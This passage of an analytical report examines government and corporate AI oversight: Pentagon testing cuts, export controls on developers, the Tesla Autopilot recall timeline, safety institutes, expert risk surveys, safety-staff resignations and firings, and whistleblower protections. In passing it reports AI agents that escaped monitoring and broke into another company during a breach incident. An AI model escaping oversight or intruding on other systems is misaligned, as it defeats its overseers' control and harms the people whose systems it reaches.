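The ratio of programmes to staff can understate the effect of the cut, because the list of programmes also became shorter. Before the cut, the office had about 3.2 programmes for each civilian employee, and with 45 posts and the shorter list it had about 3.8. If it had kept all 265 programmes, each post would have had to cover almost six. Not every removal was a loss, because Military Times reports that some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. In other cases the office decided that oversight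 was no longer necessary, and outsiders cannot tell how much its lack of staff influenced those decisions.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) draws on the office's staffing data, documents and interviews with its officials. Staff told GAO that they now had more weapons to assess, often outside their own field, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. A halt to work on one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, but set up new units for cyber and space and staffed them faster than most of its other units.

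The cuts also affected the office's authority. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly level with two-star generals, and staff without that rank now do the deputies' work in addition to their own. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the loss of senior civilians affected how relevant the military services considered the office to testing decisions. A junior official may find the same fault a deputy director would have found, but have more trouble persuading a general to delay a weapon.

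GAO found a greater risk that faulty weapons will reach troops, but no confirmed case of this happening. The lack of confirmed cases is weak reassurance so soon after the cuts, because if testers no longer examine a weapon, its faults may first appear in combat years later, and nobody may connect them with a staffing decision made in 2025.

### Promoting, buying and restraining

The Pentagon wants to use AI quickly as well as safely. Hegseth said in January 2026 that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". In 2025, the department moved the office that contains the Responsible AI Division from under the deputy secretary to under its research and engineering chief. A senior official told Federal News Network, in *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, that this was a great opportunity to move much more quickly. The multitask model predicts that the advisers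 will lose out, because delivered systems are easier to count than a problem that three advisers prevent.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University disagrees that the two aims must conflict. He told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations, and GAO argues that responsible practices would help the Pentagon adopt AI faster. Their argument holds for a test that shows a targeting tool cannot recognise a truck in snow, because the commander wants to know that too. It holds less well for monitoring after deployment, which costs money every month and may only produce reasons to withdraw a popular system.

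The Commerce Department has an even wider mix of jobs. It licenses the export of AI chips, which American companies want to sell, and it contains the federal institute that tests AI models. The government founded this institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has since renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The institute can test models and develop standards, but it is not a regulator. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will ask how the institute's mission has changed and how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence. The new names suggest a change of priorities, but they are poor evidence of what work its scientists do.

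Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, also used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. They add that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

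The episode is evidence that governments can sometimes act quickly and forcefully enough to stop an AI company. Officials acted within weeks, using a law written for another purpose. But informal negotiation leaves no public finding about what was wrong or what the company did to fix it. Anthropic may have removed the danger, officials may have overestimated it, or the company may have lobbied well. The next company to face such an order therefore cannot learn from the case what it has to do, and Congress cannot tell whether officials gave in too early. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules.

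The United States has separated the promotion of a technology from its regulation before. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then abolished it and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A separate agency has fewer reasons to overlook safety problems, though a later government can still leave its posts empty.

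Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency for AI and related technologies. They are sceptical of a popular alternative that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed, an industry-run body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. The stockbrokers' body enforces laws that Congress passed, and the SEC approves and supervises its work. An AI version without such laws or a government supervisor would have to rely on the consent of the companies it supervised.

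### Almost six years to a recall

Regulators have more experience with automated driving than with most other uses of AI, so their record gives some idea of how long oversight takes once a system is in use. The American road safety agency can investigate a suspected defect and press the manufacturer to recall the vehicles. It began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road, after cars using it crashed into stationary emergency vehicles.

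| Date | Event | Months since the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | First crash on the agency's list | 0 |
| August 2021 | The agency opens an investigation, citing 11 crashes | 43 |
| June 2022 | It moves to a more detailed engineering analysis | 53 |
| December 2023 | Tesla recalls about two million vehicles | 71 |
| April 2024 | The agency closes the case and opens another, on whether the recall worked | 75 |

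The longest stage came before the investigation. The first crash made the news, and the agency was aware of the problem for at least some of that time, but it took years to recognise that separate crashes formed a pattern. It did not order companies to report crashes involving such systems until June 2021. The investigation then took 28 months to produce a recall.

Tesla could send the correction to its cars as a software update, but crashes continued afterwards, so the agency had to find out whether the update had solved the problem. A regulator could face the same difficulty with an AI company that can replace a model overnight.

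The case is one of the agency's most prominent and may have taken longer than usual because engineers had to work out how far inattentive drivers were at fault. But the agency was slow in other cases too, and in 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that it was not meeting its own targets for completing defect investigations. The agency could also count crashes, which leave a wreck and usually a police report, while officials investigating an AI model that gives bad medical advice would have far fewer recorded incidents to count.

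### Britain and New York

The example of the UK's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, suggests that a public body can recruit people who could work for AI companies. It has advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, roughly half of which is an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. That is less than such people could earn at a leading AI company, but far more than the British government usually pays specialists. The EU unit has to recruit from the same market without this flexibility on pay.

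The institute also obtained early access to models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The companies agreed to this testing, and the institute has no power to compel them, fine them or block a release. Its mandate is limited to studying and testing models and advising the government, which may have helped it gain access and attract researchers. A company has less to fear from showing an unfinished model to scientists who cannot punish it, and researchers may prefer running experiments to enforcing rules.

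The institute therefore has stronger skills, while the Brussels unit has stronger legal powers. Neither has shown that it can do without the other's advantage. If the institute found a serious danger and the developer disagreed, the institute would have to persuade ministers to act, and they would have no quick equivalent of the Commission's power to recall a model. Because the institute depends on companies for access, it also has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with them. Giving it the power to compel companies would solve that problem but might end some of the informal cooperation that has made it useful.

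New York State is building capacity while parts of the federal government are losing it. On 17 November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce its AI laws. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says the unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. It will enforce a law on companion chatbots and the RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents from January 2027. In September the attorney general also urged workers at AI companies to report dangerous or illegal activity.

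The unit has a clearer job than the Pentagon's advisers, because it enforces laws and does not buy or promote AI. But in late November it was still looking for lawyers to hire, so it is evidence of political interest but not yet of capacity. New York City's enforcement of its law on hiring audits shows how little a state or city may do even when its legal duty is clear.

### Politics or weak organisation

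In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue instead that international governance of AI has failed because the main players do not want it enough. The United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and other countries fear losing investment or access to the technology. Wilkinson and colleagues also list weak institutions as a barrier, but they think that better-designed summits and clearer principles cannot overcome the clash of interests.

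Several of the cases above fit this explanation. The Pentagon's testing office had experienced staff until a minister removed them, and the Commerce Department could restrain Anthropic as soon as the administration wanted it to. In Europe, fears about competitiveness have delayed key rules for high-risk AI. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

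Other oversight efforts failed without obvious political opposition. Nobody campaigned against recording the lessons of AI purchases, and all four agencies accepted the idea once GAO raised it. The Pentagon's council stopped meeting because the people who organised it were busy. The EU had passed its law and wanted to recruit staff, but its pay scales made hiring difficult. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, blames the Commission's working methods, which he considers unsuited to such a fast-changing technology.

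The two explanations are hard to separate, because a government that dislikes oversight can leave posts empty instead of repealing a law. The Responsible AI Division, for example, has seven vacancies. Filling them at $250,000 each would cost less than $2 million a year, a trivial sum for the Pentagon, so lack of money cannot be the reason. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was being restructured. That may be ordinary bureaucratic caution, or the leadership may not value the work.

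Politics seems to best explain which powers exist and why a government makes large cuts. Weak organisation better explains why agencies fail at duties that everyone accepts. A charter, a better pay scale or a named person in charge could help with those failures without any change in political will, but none of these would have protected the weapons testers from Hegseth's order.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid international progress only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They point to new safety norms after the Chernobyl disaster and new banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. These examples cannot establish how often a crisis leads to better rules, because people more readily remember the crises that did. Wilkinson and colleagues partly address this by including the disjointed response to COVID-19, and they accept that crises have not reliably produced good governance.

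The Hugging Face breach, four months after the paper, was a small test of its argument. By late November the EU had questioned the companies and renewed its push for a global agreement, and New York had announced its unit. Finland, Norway and 20 other countries had called for an international body to monitor AI safety, but the US government still opposed international regulation. National and state authorities did more after the incident, while rivalry and American opposition continued to hold back international rules, much as the paper's argument would suggest.

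Even if a larger crisis changed that, governments would need people ready to act. Wilkinson and colleagues found that responses to past crises worked best when they could use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. They want AI safety institutes to have formal crisis-response powers, and the money to use them, before a crisis begins. The political opportunity to act after a disaster may be brief, and the EU unit's supporters expect the unit to need until 2030 to reach the size they want.

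## Interviews, surveys and staff accounts

A company can fill every safety post and still ignore the people in them. Researchers have interviewed staff and surveyed experts to find out whether this happens, and some employees have published their own accounts, usually when leaving. These sources can show how a decision looked from the inside, but they are poor evidence of how often such decisions occur.

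### Ethics staff without authority

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people who worked on making AI systems fair or accountable, mostly at large companies. They counted how often interviewees mentioned each practice and separated what companies already did from what staff only hoped for. The most common complaints were that nobody was accountable, that incentives were misaligned and that decision-makers reacted only to outside pressure. At a workshop on the early findings, participants recommended giving people at several levels of a company veto power.

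*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms. Interviewees found their colleagues friendly and willing to help. But ethics staff had no authority to insist on a recommendation that might delay a launch, so they had to rely on persuasion. Companies rewarded product teams for measurable results, while ethics staff struggled to prove that they had prevented any harm. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that persuasion depends on. Staff who pressed a concern took a personal risk, which was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

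Ali and colleagues call the gap between what a company announces and what it achieves "decoupling". A company may announce a policy and ignore it, or follow the policy without getting the intended result. For example, a company could follow its policy of reviewing every product for bias but release each one unchanged. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. This figure doesn't show what share of recommendations were ignored, because an auditor would count towards the 80% even if clients had ignored only one of her fifty recommendations.

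Both studies describe an earlier period. The firms in the second had at least 6,000 employees, so they probably didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were far smaller at the time. But Kroll and colleagues describe safety reviewers without a veto, and OpenAI promised after the Hugging Face breach to settle who could pause a test. This suggests that the lack of authority persisted into 2026.

Safety work may have become somewhat easier to measure. Developers now test for dangerous abilities, so a safety team can sometimes cite a score when it argues for a delay, provided nobody has made the score look better than it should.

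Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who took part refused to be recorded. The study understates the problem if the most secretive companies also treat their ethics staff worst, but overstates it if people with a grievance were the most eager to talk.

### What 272 experts meant by 14%

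In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three.

The study covered 24 risks, and experts judged the severity only of those they claimed to know about. Of these experts, 155 claimed expertise in governance failure, which the study defined as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI, so that nobody can manage the risks properly. For each risk they judged, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or comparable harm such as a global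 collapse of democracy.

Experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm under two scenarios. Under business as usual, where companies and governments add nothing to their existing measures against AI risks, the panel gave competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing such harm. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14–17% covering both competition and governance failure, so the figure for governance failure is presumably about 14%. In the second scenario, where companies and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts against these risks, the figure for competition fell to 7%.

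The 14% is the average of the experts' estimates of how likely governance failure is to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030. It is not the probability that governance will fail, or the share of experts who expect a catastrophe. The average would be 14% if every expert said 14%, but also if four-fifths said 5% and the rest said 50%. One panellist's estimate was 40%.

The figures for different risks also cannot be added together, because the same disaster could count under several headings. The panellist who said 40% reasoned that governance failure leads to other harms, including racing and unsafe releases. The study's 95% confidence interval for competition is 12.0% to 21.6%, which indicates how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts. The true risk could lie well outside that range if the experts share a mistaken view.

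The estimates may be too high. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, but only 20% of them completed the survey, and other respondents volunteered. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to complete such a survey or volunteer for it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The scenario is also out of date, because companies have added monitoring and paused training since the panel answered.

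Only nine panellists said they worked for a leading AI developer, so the study mostly records how outsiders see these companies' incentives. The panel considered developers and governments the most responsible for reducing the risks, and users and the public the most exposed to them. Saeri and colleagues argue that competition discourages developers from taking precautions and encourages them to lobby for weaker rules, so both developers and governments could fail to reduce the risks. One more hopeful panellist suggested that developers could form a jointly owned insurance company that set minimum standards and policed its members.

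### Leaving over culture

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its framework for assessing dangerous models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

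He mainly criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. The first claim is nearly true by definition, because a company that relies on failures to learn what to fix must have some. Whether they are acceptable depends on how serious they are. Trial and error works well when a mistake wastes a customer's afternoon, but badly when it lets agents break into another company.

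Robinson wants AI developers to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that those industries learned their methods from disasters that killed thousands of people. The comparison is therefore a good argument for borrowing those methods, but it does not show that a new industry can avoid trial and error altogether.

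OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Its record in 2026 partly supports both sides. Most of its pauses followed an incident, which is consistent with Robinson's criticism, but it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests.

Robinson was involved in twelve launches, which gave him a wider view than most employees have. But outsiders cannot easily check a judgement about culture unless they know which warnings managers set aside, and at which launch. He also wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the company's pace made this almost impossible.

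Other departures in 2026 offer fewer claims that can be checked. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he did not specify why he was leaving. The same week, the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but that Hitzig predicted the incentive to earn advertising income would gradually weaken those promises.

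The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives" by racing. Statements like this are good evidence that some insiders believe competition is making their employers reckless, but not good evidence that it is. The belief can matter even if it is wrong, because an engineer who thinks rivals will never slow down has less reason to ask her own company to do so.

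### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, which the researchers deny. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

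The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, traces the dispute to a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking design details to a safety researcher outside the company. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Korbak says the company gave a different reason, the way he had communicated with METR about the Hugging Face breach, although talking to METR was his job.

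OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. All three had been posting about AI safety for weeks while still employed, which supports the company's account. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

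The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking, even if the three researchers did exactly what OpenAI says they did. Suppose an employee would lose shares worth $2 million if the company fired her, and she thinks that talking frankly to an outside evaluator carries a 2% risk of that. Her expected loss is $40,000. If the dismissals raise her estimate of the risk to 10%, her expected loss rises to $200,000. The company could reduce this effect by stating precisely what staff may tell evaluators. That will matter more once outside assessors are working inside the company, as OpenAI has promised.

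### Silence and deafness

In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken coined the term "organisational silence" for situations in which employees widely withhold concerns because they think speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The two reasons call for different remedies. Protection from dismissal helps employees who are afraid to speak, but not those who stay silent because managers ignored earlier warnings.

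Some organisations do not act on the warnings they receive. Officials kept Robodebt going after lawyers had questioned its legality. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised worries about security and monitoring with executives before some of the agents escaped. Those executives would have learned nothing new from another internal hotline. Employees in that position can only inform someone new by going outside the organisation, for example to a regulator, a court or a journalist.

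*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that outsiders or staff uncovered, more than any other group. The media exposed 13%, regulators from outside finance 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

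Among employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to come forward. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The rewards may not explain the whole gap, since healthcare differs from other industries in many other ways. The figures also cover only frauds that somebody discovered.

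The finding that staff know things auditors miss probably applies to AI companies, where outsiders see even less. The finding on rewards is harder to apply. Fraud is illegal, and the government can pay the person who reported it out of the money it recovers. A developer that releases a model after too little testing may not have broken any law, and there may be no money to recover.

Reports from staff could also supply the complaints about lenient decisions that are missing in Prendergast's model. An employee who knows that an AI model passed its review on weak evidence is one of the few people who can make such a complaint.

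### What the law protects

The main protections for AI staff in the United States and the EU differ in whom they cover and what a person may report.

| Law | What it protects | Main gap for AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| US federal securities law | Reports of securities violations to the SEC, with a reward of 10–30% of penalties above $1 million | Covers an unsafe model only if the company also misled investors |
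| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Reports by safety staff at leading developers of catastrophic danger or breaches of the law | Covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Reports by current and former workers of illegal acts, or of a substantial and specific danger to public safety | A danger that has not yet harmed anyone may be hard to show to be specific |
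| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Reports by workers, former workers and contractors of breaches of the Act | The Act generally exempts tests before a model's release |

The largest gap is in American federal law, which has no general protection for people who report a serious but legal danger from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close this gap. California's law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed, which may help employees who stay silent because they expect no response.

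In September 2026, New York's attorney general asked workers at AI companies for "information about dangerous and potentially illegal activity", according to The Legal 500. An employee who reads this literally might not report something dangerous but lawful, although the state's whistleblower law could protect her if she did. She also has to trust that someone competent will read her report.

### Those who leave and those who stay

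People who resign and publish an essay usually disagree with the company more strongly than colleagues who stay. Some are also starting careers as critics, which a dramatic account can help. After an accident, a former employee may remember ordinary disputes as warnings.

Employees who stay have reasons to say less than they know. They may own shares whose value depends on the company's reputation, feel loyal to their colleagues, or believe that they can do more good from inside. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing employee, refused to sign and the terms became public. When 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter in June 2024 asking for the right to warn the public, all the signatories who still worked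 at OpenAI remained anonymous.

It is therefore hard to estimate how many employees are worried from the number who speak out publicly. Ten public critics would imply 100 worried employees if one in ten worried employees is willing to speak out, but 1,000 if only one in a hundred is.

Resignations can also make a company look safer in staff surveys. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 employees think that it takes too many risks. If 100 of them leave and the company replaces them with people who have no such concerns, the share of worried employees will fall from 30% to 20%, even though the company is no safer.

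An anonymous survey of all the safety staff at several developers, run by an outside body, would avoid some of these biases if most people answered. It should ask about events as well as opinions, for instance whether an employee had recommended a delay in the past six months and what happened next. It should also go to people who left during the year. Companies could then compare the answers with their own records of alerts and launches, and an outside auditor could check a sample of both.
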